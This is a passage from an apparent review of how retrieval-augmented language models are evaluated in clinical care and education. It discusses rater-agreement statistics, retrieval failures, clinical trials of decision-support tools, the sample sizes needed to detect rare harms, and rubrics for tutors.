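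None of those panels would have met QUEST's example threshold of 0.7. The threshold is harder to reach when most answers are good. Two reviewers who each call half of the answers safe must agree on 85% of all answers to reach it, while two who each call 90% safe must agree on almost 95%. A team that keeps revising its instructions until kappa reaches 0.7 may remove ambiguity from the rubric, or it may train reviewers to ignore legitimate differences of opinion.

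### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers at a time. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of reviewers, even if some of them skipped some answers. It is based on disagreement:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In the same example, the reviewers disagree on 10% of the answers. If the 200 ratings were paired at random, 18.1% of the pairs would disagree. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.181 = 0.45, which is almost the same as kappa and low for the same reason.

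Kappa and alpha differ more on rating scales. Unweighted kappa treats the disagreement between a 4 and a 5 as equal to that between a 1 and a 5. Alpha can weight disagreements by the square of the distance, so the first pair counts as 1 and the second as 16. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that alpha can't separate systematic bias from random error. A pharmacist who always marks one point lower than a colleague can lower alpha as much as two pharmacists who mark erratically, though the first problem is much easier to correct.

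Agreement also depends on what the reviewers judge. In *MedTutor* (2026), which describes a retrieval-based system for medical education, two radiologists reached an alpha of 0.66 on one model's textbook summaries, 0.49 on the relevance of research papers and only 0.05 on the quality of multiple-choice questions. A single alpha for the whole study would not have shown how little they agreed on the questions.

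Reviewers who agree closely can still be wrong, since they may share the same outdated belief. But their level of agreement is a reasonable target for language-model judges. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), no single unmodified model matched the physicians' agreement with each other on all five tasks.

### Eighteen experts and 800 answers

Kim and colleagues carried out most of these steps on an unusually large scale. They took 100 questions patients had asked on an online consultation platform and 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered every question twice, once with the top 16 retrieved passages and once with none, producing 800 answers.

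Eighteen experts then made 80,482 judgements, many of them about the 1,924 must-have statements. Nine medical students assessed the passages and references, while nine residents and clinical fellows assessed the answers. All had written guidelines, example cases and calibration meetings. Each resident or fellow assessed all four answers to a question in random order, without knowing which model had written each one or whether it had used retrieval. The researchers removed the reference lists to keep this hidden. To measure agreement, a different annotator repeated a random sample of each task without seeing the original labels.

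| Task | Judgements | Krippendorff's alpha (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the passage support the must-have statement? | 30,784 | 0.76 (0.64–0.85) |
| Does the reference come from this retrieved passage? | 26,032 | 0.93 (0.91–0.94) |
| Is the statement in the answer factual? | 15,970 | 0.51 (0.37–0.64) |
| Does the answer contain the must-have statement? | 7,696 | 0.74 (0.67–0.81) |

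Agreement was highest for matching references to passages, which is largely clerical. It was lowest for factuality, which requires medical knowledge beyond the texts supplied. Alpha for factuality is also lower because the large majority of statements were factual. If 92% were factual, for example, an alpha of 0.51 would correspond to agreement on about 93% of statements. As in the kappa example, the disagreements would matter most for the few statements that at least one reviewer considered false.

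The search often failed to find relevant information. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. Coverage was higher for patient questions (53.6%) than for exam-style questions (27.8%). When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of this material in its answer.

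The models then cited many irrelevant passages from the search results and left out most of the relevant ones. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41.3% were relevant, and it cited fewer than half of the relevant passages available to it. For Llama, 43.0% of the cited passages were relevant, but it cited only 27.4% of the relevant passages available. A doctor who opened every retrieved passage cited in an answer would, on average, find support for 30.6% of the must-have statements with GPT-4o and 22.1% with Llama.

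Retrieval also made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no false statements fell from 68% to 62% (12 fewer out of 200), and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. This measure is strict because answers had about 20 assessed statements on average, and a single false one failed the whole answer. Factuality by statement fell by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. Completeness by statement barely changed for GPT-4o but fell by 5.3 points for Llama.

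With 200 questions and only moderate agreement on factuality, chance could explain part of the six-point fall. The scoring rule may also have contributed. Reviewers had to mark a statement as not factual if they couldn't verify it, and they did not have the reference lists, so they could have rejected correct but obscure details from retrieved papers.

To see where completeness was lost, Kim and colleagues sorted the must-have statements by what had happened to their supporting evidence. The figures show how many of the statements the answers contained, with partial coverage counting as half:

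| Supporting evidence | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama without retrieval | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

Both models included more of the essential facts when they had retrieved and cited evidence for them. When the evidence was missing or uncited, they left out facts that they had included without retrieval. The 16 retrieved passages may have made the models less likely to use facts from their training.

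### The repaired pipeline

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both weaknesses. To improve the search, they had the model first answer the question without retrieval, then used its answer and reasoning as the query. To remove irrelevant passages, they trained a filter on the experts' labels for 3,200 question-passage pairs. They tested the combination on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks that they had not used to design it.

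| Model | No retrieval | Conventional retrieval | Repaired retrieval | Repaired compared with none (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% | −1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% | +1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% | +1.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% | +0.6 |
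| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% | +2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% | +6.6 |

The repaired pipeline beat conventional retrieval for all nine models, but the two strongest models did no better with it than without any retrieval. GPT-5.4 scored one point lower with the repaired pipeline than without retrieval, a difference small enough to be chance. With conventional retrieval it scored 2.6 points lower, which is too large to be chance, and on 1,278 published clinical cases it scored 5.0 points lower. A team that compared only the two retrieval systems would have seen a clear improvement and missed that GPT-5.4 did at least as well without retrieval.

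Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what public medical texts contain, so retrieved passages add little and can mislead. The design of the repair may also have limited their performance. The filter was a version of Llama-3.1-8B, so the weakest model in the test was selecting evidence for the strongest. Its F1 score against the experts' labels was only 0.62. Searching with the model's own first answer can also reinforce a mistake. In one child's case, the model first suggested parvovirus, and the search returned evidence about parvovirus but none about ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis.

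The benchmarks test published knowledge, not a hospital's own protocols or patient records, so these results don't show that retrieval is useless for strong models in a hospital. The study's one private test set was 2,019 dermatology consultation records from Yale, for which a model had to list likely diagnoses. With the repaired pipeline, the first diagnosis listed was correct more often, by 10.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.3 for Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were not tested on these records because the data had to stay on the institution's own computers. The models that were tested still searched public medical texts, not the hospital's protocols.

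For 40 of these records, two dermatology residents rated the smaller Llama's diagnoses without knowing which system had produced them. Their kappa was 0.50 for whether a diagnosis was appropriate and 0.45 for whether the list had missed a serious one, and a senior dermatologist settled their disagreements. The top three diagnoses included an appropriate one in 72.5% of cases without retrieval, 75% with conventional retrieval and 85% with the repaired version. With only 40 cases, these differences could be due to chance. All three versions missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in the same number of cases, 6 of the 40.

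### Older models, one configuration and the question of cause

Experts judged only GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on the original 200 questions, and much stronger models have since replaced both. Newer models may choose better citations and ignore irrelevant passages more reliably, but GPT-5.4's losses on the benchmarks suggest that poor retrieval can still harm a stronger model.

The experts also examined only one configuration, which always searched once and used the user's question unchanged. Kim and colleagues based it on a survey of 35 published medical systems, so it represents common practice. A system that searches several times, or decides when to search, could fail in different places. So could one that searches a small, well-maintained prescribing guide, where the top 16 passages are selected from far fewer candidates.

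The links between evidence and answer quality are associations and don't prove cause. Without retrieval, GPT-4o already included fewer of the must-have statements for which the search later found nothing (58.1%) than of those it later retrieved and cited evidence for (63.7%). The statements with no evidence were probably harder or more obscure from the start. Comparing each group with and without retrieval reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A citation may also be a result of including a fact, if the model selects the fact first and then a passage to support it.

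The tests of the repaired pipeline are better evidence of cause, because each model answered the same questions with and without the changes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the filter alone raised benchmark accuracy by 3.9 points over no retrieval, the new search queries alone by 4.8, and both together by 6.6. These results show that the changes improved accuracy, but not that any particular answer improved because the model had the right passage. To test that, an evaluator could take questions for which the search had found the dosing table, withhold the table from the model for a random half, and have clinicians grade the answers without knowing which were written without the table.

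## Testing systems with clinicians and patients

Clinicians can rate a system's answer about enoxaparin as correct, complete and safe before anyone has used it to treat a patient. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors the system also needs to know how they use the answers and what then happens to patients.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose a retrieval system answers 92% of a hospital's stored dosing questions correctly, and the hospital concludes that its doctors should start using it. That conclusion depends on five premises, each of which needs separate evidence.

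| Premise | How it could fail | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The score is accurate | The automatic judge passes answers with dangerous doses | Clinicians regrade a random sample |
| It holds for other questions | The test set has few patients with kidney failure | New questions from the hospital's own doctors, some of them reworded |
| It holds in real work | The patient's kidney result is missing, or the answer arrives after the doctor has prescribed | Silent running beside normal care, then a workflow pilot |
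| Users act well on the answers | A doctor follows a wrong dose or ignores a right one | Doctors' decisions with and without the system |
| Outcomes improve | Pharmacists already catch the dosing errors, so patients gain nothing | A randomised comparison of bleeds, clots and deaths |

Small doubts about each premise add up. Someone who is 90% sure of each one, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only 59% sure of all five. If the hospital wants the system mainly to save time, the last premise becomes that outcomes get no worse. Testing this premise requires a trial designed for it, because a small trial that finds no difference may have missed a real one.

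Systems that score well on one set of questions often do worse on others. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from written requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. For each of 100 cases, specialists chose ten variants that changed details such as the medical history without changing the correct advice. Every system scored lower on the variants, but the scores of four commercial retrieval tools for clinicians fell less than those of the general models.

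A tool's performance can also depend on where it is used. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries tried OpenEvidence, a retrieval tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, on ten common conditions. They rated 88% of the results as completely or almost entirely accurate, but the results of searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than those from elsewhere. The raters were the study's own authors and made only 80 evaluations, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

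The same product may score differently depending on how testers access it. Wu and colleagues tested systems through a direct software connection and also tested some clinical products by hand, as a doctor would use them, on about a tenth of the benchmark. Wherever they had both results, the one by hand was worse. The tests by hand ran in April and May 2026 and the others in May and June, so product updates could explain part of the gap.

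### Study designs and how often researchers use them

In simulated cases, clinicians work through written patient histories with and without the system. No patient can be harmed, and researchers can include dangers that rarely come up on a ward, such as two guidelines that recommend different doses. But the participants know that no patient depends on their answers, and the written case usually includes the facts they need.

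In silent running, the system processes live cases while staff treat the patients as usual without seeing its output. Reviewers later compare its advice with what the staff did. This shows how well the system handles missing blood results and hurried notes, but not whether a doctor would have followed the advice. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* reports a study close to this design. The researchers ran a retrieval system on real notes from one emergency department, and it agreed with an expert panel about as well as expert nurses did. Because they used stored notes, they couldn't test whether the advice would have arrived in time.

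In a workflow pilot, the intended users try the system in conditions close to their normal work. Zhao and colleagues suggest measuring time, trust and the handover of difficult cases to a clinician. They list hidden delays and excessive trust among the common failures.

In a prospective clinical study, researchers fix the protocol and the outcomes before patients enter. The strongest design assigns the system at random. For tools that clinicians use, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes randomising clinicians or whole institutions. This prevents a doctor who learned the reduced enoxaparin dose from the system in the morning from using that knowledge to treat a control patient in the afternoon. Choosing outcomes is also difficult. Dosing errors are fairly easy to trace to the tool, but deaths matter more and have many other causes.

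After deployment, the hospital monitors the system for new errors and changes in performance. The review of 157 healthcare studies by Zhao and colleagues shows how seldom researchers get this far:

| Setting | Studies | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 140 | 89.2% |
| Simulated cases | 37 | 23.6% |
| Workflow pilot or user study | 17 | 10.8% |
| Prospective clinical study | 2 | 1.3% |
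| Deployment or later monitoring | 3 | 1.9% |

The categories overlap. Studies with simulated cases could also count as offline, and the prospective and deployment studies are all among the 17 that included a pilot or user study. At most five of the 157 therefore studied a system in patient care. The review has no separate category for silent running.

A study may be described as prospective in its abstract even if no patients took part. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* describes its study as prospective and single-blind, but it was an offline evaluation, planned in advance, in which six models were asked 50 questions from a German guideline on mouth cancer.

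### Evidence on retrieval systems

*Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few randomised trials of a retrieval system. It was published after Zhao and colleagues had finished their search. The researchers assigned 45 dialysis patients at three South Korean hospitals to a personalised chatbot, a general chatbot with the same knowledge base, or standard care. The personalised chatbot took account of each patient's laboratory results, medicines and type of dialysis. After four weeks, the 42 remaining patients used a five-point scale to rate how much more information they needed about medication and diet.

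The average need was 2.93 with the personalised chatbot and 3.86 with the general one, a difference of 0.86 standard deviations. With 14 patients per group, the true difference could plausibly be from 0.08 to 1.63 standard deviations. Compared with standard care, the personalised chatbot did better by 0.64 standard deviations for medication and 0.54 for diet, but either difference could be due to chance. The trial therefore supports personalised over general advice, but doesn't establish that either chatbot is better than none. Since both chatbots used retrieval, the trial also can't show what retrieval contributed.

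The outcome was the patients' own sense of needing information, which Hwang and colleagues distinguish from a lack of knowledge. A patient may feel less need for information because the chatbot answered the question well or because it gave a confident wrong answer. Hwang and colleagues estimate that a full trial would need 50 to 55 patients per group.

OpenEvidence has many more users, but studies of it mostly compare answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinicians compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on questions that had come up in practice. They judged accuracy, usefulness, completeness, source quality and how easily a reader could check the sources. The researchers also analysed the results by answer length and by whether the rater was a registered OpenEvidence user, two likely sources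 of bias.

A news report by the medical publisher JMIR, apparently about the same study, says that OpenEvidence did better than the general models. It also says that the company helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the doctors who rated the answers. A study published in June 2026 had reached the opposite conclusion, and OpenEvidence questioned the motives behind it. That study's researchers stand by their results and say they disclosed their interests. Even if the two studies agreed, a preference for one tool's answers would not show that doctors who use it treat patients better.

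Wu and colleagues provide better evidence on safety, though again without patients. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions across the 100 cases for benefit and harm, and an automatic grader checked which ones each system recommended or left out. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. The four retrieval tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among them. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

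More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or follow-up. Faithfulness scores would not detect these, because they are based only on what an answer contains. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. The benchmark did not score citations. It also can't show that retrieval caused the retrieval tools' lead, since commercial products differ from general models in their instructions and often in the underlying model.

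Studies that follow users are often too small or incomplete to show much. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) reports a pilot in which 25 physicians and four medical students used an AI assistant and kept diaries. Only 16 of the 29 completed the final evaluation, which asked whether they would recommend it. If satisfied users were more likely to stay, the result would be more favourable than the whole group's experience. A registered trial is designed to compare how OpenEvidence and GPT-4 affect the decisions of internal medicine physicians, but its target is 27 participants, according to Syfrah, a website that republishes registry entries.

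### Trials of systems without retrieval

Larger studies have tested language models without retrieval. They show what clinicians and patients do with a model's advice, but they can't show whether retrieval works.

Wu and colleagues gave 101 American doctors six cases each from their benchmark, two to work on with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. The doctors' plans scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below those of the leading models working alone. Doctors exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case with the model and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included all its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the model's own. A hospital that knew only the model's own score would therefore have overestimated the benefit of giving it to doctors.

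Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a tool called AI Consult in everyday care. The tool runs in the background of the electronic record and checks each stage of a visit. A green signal means no concern, yellow comes with advice, and red means the clinician must read a warning before continuing. The studies used GPT-4o with a summary of Kenyan guidelines in its instructions and describe no retrieval step.

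Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits. When GPT-4.1 graded the same kind of notes, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, so a hospital that relied on the automatic grades would have overestimated the benefit.

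The reviewers saw only records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some apparent errors may have disappeared because the documentation improved. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The team included employees of Penda and of OpenAI, which makes the model.

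A later trial measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

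After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool, and adjustment probably reversed this because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, saw 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. Agweyu and colleagues estimate an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so the result makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

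Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were about 70% higher. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. But clinicians followed only 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and the panel considered their decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in just 28.4% of cases. Much of the good advice was therefore not used in treatment, which may be one reason the better notes did not clearly reduce treatment failure.

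Members of the public also need to know how to use a chatbot. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, randomised people in 11 Chinese provinces to use a health chatbot either straight away or after short training videos. Evaluators used the conversations to score how aware the 2,113 people analysed were of their own health needs, and the scores averaged 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without. Both groups used the same chatbot, so a test of its answers alone would have missed the difference. The trial had no usual-care group, partly because doctors were so scarce, so it can't show whether the chatbot was better than a normal visit.

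The chatbot passed the safety checks in all 1,200 simulated conversations, but in a rural pilot only four of ten consultations in mountainous areas reached the end, because the network was too weak. Li and colleagues had to add offline functions before the trial.

### Why small tests miss rare harms

Suppose clinicians review 200 answers and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance that n randomly chosen answers contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

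(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 200 answers, the limit is about 1.5%. If doctors ask the system 1,000 questions a day, an error rate at that limit would mean 15 serious errors a day.

| Answers reviewed, none with a serious error | Highest compatible error rate | Serious errors at 1,000 questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 a day |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 a day |
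| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But they hold only if the sample is random and reviewers notice every serious error. If reviewers notice only half, the limit for 200 answers doubles to about 3%. An overall limit can also hide a dangerously high error rate in one group of questions. If ten of the 200 answers concern severe kidney disease, finding no serious errors in those ten is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% for such questions.

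A small audit can miss rare unsafe responses. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's staff audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and found no unsafe responses. In the later trial, experts rated 11 of 1,000 red alerts (1.1%) as unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 as somewhat so. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the tool had changed and red alerts are not typical outputs. Still, if 1.1% of the earlier responses had been unsafe, an audit of 100 cases would have found none about a third of the time.

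An unsafe answer does not always harm a patient, since the clinician may reject it. Measuring harm therefore requires many more patients. The Kenyan trial recorded 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, none of which reviewers attributed to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that this does not show that care with the tool was as safe as care without it. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

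A hospital can find more errors with the same effort by focusing its tests on dangerous situations, such as a missing kidney result or two conflicting dosing tables. However, the error rate in these tests doesn't apply to everyday questions.

### How changes make an earlier result expire

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, corpus, search settings and instructions. Suppose the pharmacy adds a column to the enoxaparin table. The splitting program might now separate the doses from their headings, and the system could give the wrong dose in reply to a question it answered correctly last month, even though the model is the same. Changing the model can also cause errors when the table stays the same, because the new model may not use information from the table that the old one used.

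Researchers can avoid this during a trial by keeping the system fixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a chatbot that was frozen before patients were enrolled. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the tested version may be old by the time the results are published. The Kenyan trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o and enrolled its last patient that July, but the journal did not accept the paper until June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for a point in time. Freezing the corpus of a retrieval system could also be dangerous, because the system would keep recommending a dose after a safety warning about it. A trial protocol therefore needs a rule for urgent updates.

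Some evidence still applies after a system changes. Penda's findings about when to interrupt a clinician probably apply to a newer model, but the rate of unsafe alerts may not. If one document changes, a hospital could retest the questions that depend on it. A new model needs a broader test in which clinicians compare the old and new answers to the same questions. The reference answers also need updating, or the test will penalise a system for following current guidance.

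Users also change their behaviour during a study. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in the AI group that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid the errors that triggered these alerts. The tool's effect also grew after Penda actively encouraged its use. Over a longer period, clinicians might instead come to rely on the tool and check less for themselves, which a short trial would miss.

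For systems already in use, Zhao and colleagues recommend recording every version, logging incidents, regularly rechecking retrieval and evidence, and setting thresholds for switching back to an earlier version. Korom and colleagues found no safety report in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm, but people file such reports only if they notice a problem and connect it with the tool. Clinicians should therefore also review a random sample of answers, including those that nobody complained about.

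### Whether low-risk uses need less evidence

A program that helps pharmacists find a page in the hospital's own guide hardly needs a trial with 100,000 patients, because a pharmacist who gets the wrong page will notice and look up the right one by hand. Delaying a system's use for more testing can also harm patients. Wu and colleagues argue that evaluators should compare AI advice with what patients would otherwise get, which in some places is a long wait for a specialist.

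The argument is sound when users can recognise errors and correct them easily, but a low-risk label doesn't guarantee either. Patient education, for example, can carry serious risks even though it sounds safer than prescribing. Hwang and colleagues point out that the answer to "Can I eat bananas?" differs between dialysis patients. Bananas contain a lot of potassium, which can build up to dangerous levels when the kidneys fail. Advice to eat more potassium-rich fruit may suit most people but seriously harm one of these patients, who may not be able to tell that it is wrong.

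A chatbot intended for general education will also get questions that depend on a patient's own condition. In the Korean trial, diet was the most common topic, with 205 of 691 queries, and safe answers to dietary questions can depend on blood results the chatbot may not have.

For uses like this, a hospital may not need evidence of better survival before a supervised pilot, but it needs evidence that the system detects when a question is no longer low-risk. The personalised chatbot in the Korean trial was designed to request a recent potassium level before giving dietary advice if none was on record. Evaluators can test that rule offline by removing the potassium result from several hundred simulated patient records, asking about food in many ways, and counting how often the chatbot gives advice without first requesting the level.

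## How course assistants and tutors are evaluated

A course assistant may answer students' questions, set practice quizzes, explain university rules or help a teacher write an exam. Each of these tasks needs its own test, but researchers have mostly measured the quality of the assistant's output and seldom checked whether the assistant achieved its purpose.

### What researchers measured in 47 chatbots

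The broadest count comes from a survey of educational chatbots that use retrieval, for which two researchers searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar in February 2025 and found 47 relevant works, most from 2024. In 20, the chatbot gives access to a body of documents. In 14, it supports learning more directly, for example with quizzes, and in 7 it helps students with organisational matters such as university procedures. In a few others, it helps students choose courses, or helps teachers write questions or analyse students' work.

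The developers borrowed their criteria from several fields. Precision and recall came from search research, and similarity to a human-written text came from language processing. Criteria such as clarity and the right amount of information came from research on conversation, and satisfaction questionnaires and response times came from software design. One team also calculated the cost, $1.65 per student. Ragas, which automatically scores faithfulness and relevance, was the most common scheme designed for retrieval systems, though only 4 of the 47 works used it. In two of those four, the scores differed by no more than 0.01 between models or between types of question, so they did little to distinguish good performance from bad.

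According to the survey, none of the 47 works measured whether the chatbot achieved the purpose it was built for. The survey calls this an "appalling weakness" and proposes eight tests, each for a different purpose. The table lists five of them and a way each could mislead.

| Purpose of the chatbot | Proposed comparison with a control group | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a subject | Test scores before and after a period of use | Students may have the chatbot's help during the final test |
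| Finding source material | Project or exam grades | The chatbot may have written part of the project |
| Explaining university procedures | Number of help requests to staff | Students may believe a wrong answer and not ask anyone |
| Choosing courses | Share of students who drop the course they chose | The chatbot may recommend only easy courses |
| Writing test questions | Teachers' writing time and the quality of the questions | Teachers may leave out the time they spend checking |

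The survey also recommends that the experimental group include only students who used the chatbot, and the control group only non-users. This could bias an otherwise fair comparison, because students who choose to use a chatbot may be more motivated or more confused than those who don't.

In *BLADE*, Jayaweera, Huang and Dorr (2026) gave 85 students in a language-processing course three quizzes each. Students could use a retrieval assistant, the course materials or both, and these conditions rotated across the quizzes. Scores did not differ significantly between the three conditions, but students who actually used both resources scored about 15 points lower than those who used only the assistant. This may be because students who were already struggling looked for help in more places. The quizzes also measured what students could do with help at hand, which may differ from what they had learned.

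In *TeachMateGPT*, Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) had three practising teachers rate 198 test questions that their system had written from a Bangladeshi science textbook. The system scored 0.96 on faithfulness, compared with 0.68 for a simpler retrieval system. However, a question copied from a textbook definition would score well on faithfulness even though it might test only memory. Measuring the benefit to teachers would also require timing their work and checking whether the questions separate students who understand the topic from those who don't.

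Later work shows only limited improvement. *Retrieval-augmented generation for educational application* (2025), a survey published four months after the search for the 47 works, lists hallucinations, incomplete or outdated knowledge, computing costs and support for images and other media as open challenges. Its abstract does not mention measuring what students learn. Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, still call the classroom evidence on AI tutors thin and say that most evaluations rely on simulation, expert labels or automatic scores. Some experiments do measure learning. Jayaweera and colleagues cite one from 2024 in which a retrieval tutor improved students' retention compared with no assistance, so the finding of none among the 47 works may be slightly too harsh on the field.

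### When support, preference and trust diverge

In *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether answers improve the more closely they follow a textbook. They worked with the developers of Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor used mainly by low-income students in four African countries. They took 51 questions that real students had posted on another maths platform, such as how to multiply fractions. For each question, a search program picked one section of an open prealgebra textbook.

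GPT-3.5 then answered every question three times: without the textbook, with a textbook section and an instruction to use it only if relevant, and with the section and an instruction to refer to its content. Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked the answers, with three or four of them ranking the answers to each question. They preferred the answers written when the model could ignore an irrelevant section. They saw the answers that had to refer to the section as the best supported, but ranked them no better than the answers written without the textbook. The preferred answers did not seem significantly better supported than those written without the textbook. A developer who chose the prompt that produced the best-supported answers would therefore have chosen one whose answers the educators liked less.

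An extra, more extreme prompt had the model repeat the student's question and then copy out the most relevant paragraph. The output scored highest on word-by-word measures of support, although it did not adapt the explanation to the student.

Poor retrieval may account for part of the result. Only a third of the questions had an at least partially relevant textbook section, and a model that must refer to an irrelevant section will probably write a worse answer. The researchers found no significant link between relevance and preference, but with only 51 questions they could easily have missed one. Raters also agreed little on how well the textbook supported an answer (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35). No students took part, and Levonian and colleagues point out that the answer a student prefers may not be the one that teaches best.

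Giving a tutor course material can make its answers more accurate but lower people's trust in them. A German research team tested several versions of a tutor on 281 questions about one lecture. Two raters who knew the lecture scored how truthful the answers were, and two who did not know it scored how much they trusted the answers, all on a scale from 1 to 7. Giving GPT-4 the lecture slides and transcripts raised its truthfulness score from about 5.4 to 6.1 but lowered its trust score from 6.3 to 3.8.

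Refusals explain much of the fall in trust. When given the lecture material, GPT-4 more often replied that it could not answer, and the raters gave such replies low marks. Among replies that contained an answer, trust fell only from 6.3 to 5.6. In a follow-up with 15 people, average trust was 5.4 for replies with an answer and 3.3 for those without. Raters also tended to trust longer answers more.

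The size of these effects is uncertain because the study used two raters per score, one lecture and models from 2023. The raters of trust were chosen because they could not judge correctness, so their scores are weak evidence of whether trust was deserved. If a lecture does not cover a topic, the best reply may be to say so, and a developer who tried to maximise trust might remove that behaviour.

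### Rubrics for teaching quality

A rubric for teaching quality measures what a response does for the student. In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) combined four earlier schemes into one with eight dimensions for rating responses to students' mistakes in mathematics. They also built a benchmark, MRBench, from 192 conversations that stop just after a mistake or a sign of confusion. In 60 conversations a human tutor was teaching a real student, and in the other 132 a language model played the student.

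Seven language models each wrote the tutor's next reply. With the human tutors' own replies, this produced 1,596 responses. Annotators gave each response one of three labels on every dimension, and the score is the share of responses that received the desired label. These are the results for two of the stronger models and for the expert human tutors:

| Dimension | Desired response | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-405B | Expert tutors |
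|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Recognises the mistake | 94% | 94% | 76% |
| Mistake location | Points to where it is | 84% | 84% | 63% |
| Revealing the answer | Does not give the final answer | 53% | 81% | 91% |
| Guidance | Gives a correct and relevant hint or explanation | 76% | 77% | 67% |
| Actionability | Makes the student's next step clear | 46% | 74% | 76% |
| Coherence | Fits what the student has said | 90% | 92% | 79% |
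| Tone | Is encouraging | 38% | 16% | 92% |
| Human-likeness | Sounds natural | 90% | 91% | 88% |

GPT-4 was excellent at finding mistakes but revealed the answer almost half the time. It would have scored highly on a test of factual accuracy, which would not have detected this weakness. The models' low scores for tone look worse than they are, because neutral replies counted as failures and no reply was offensive.

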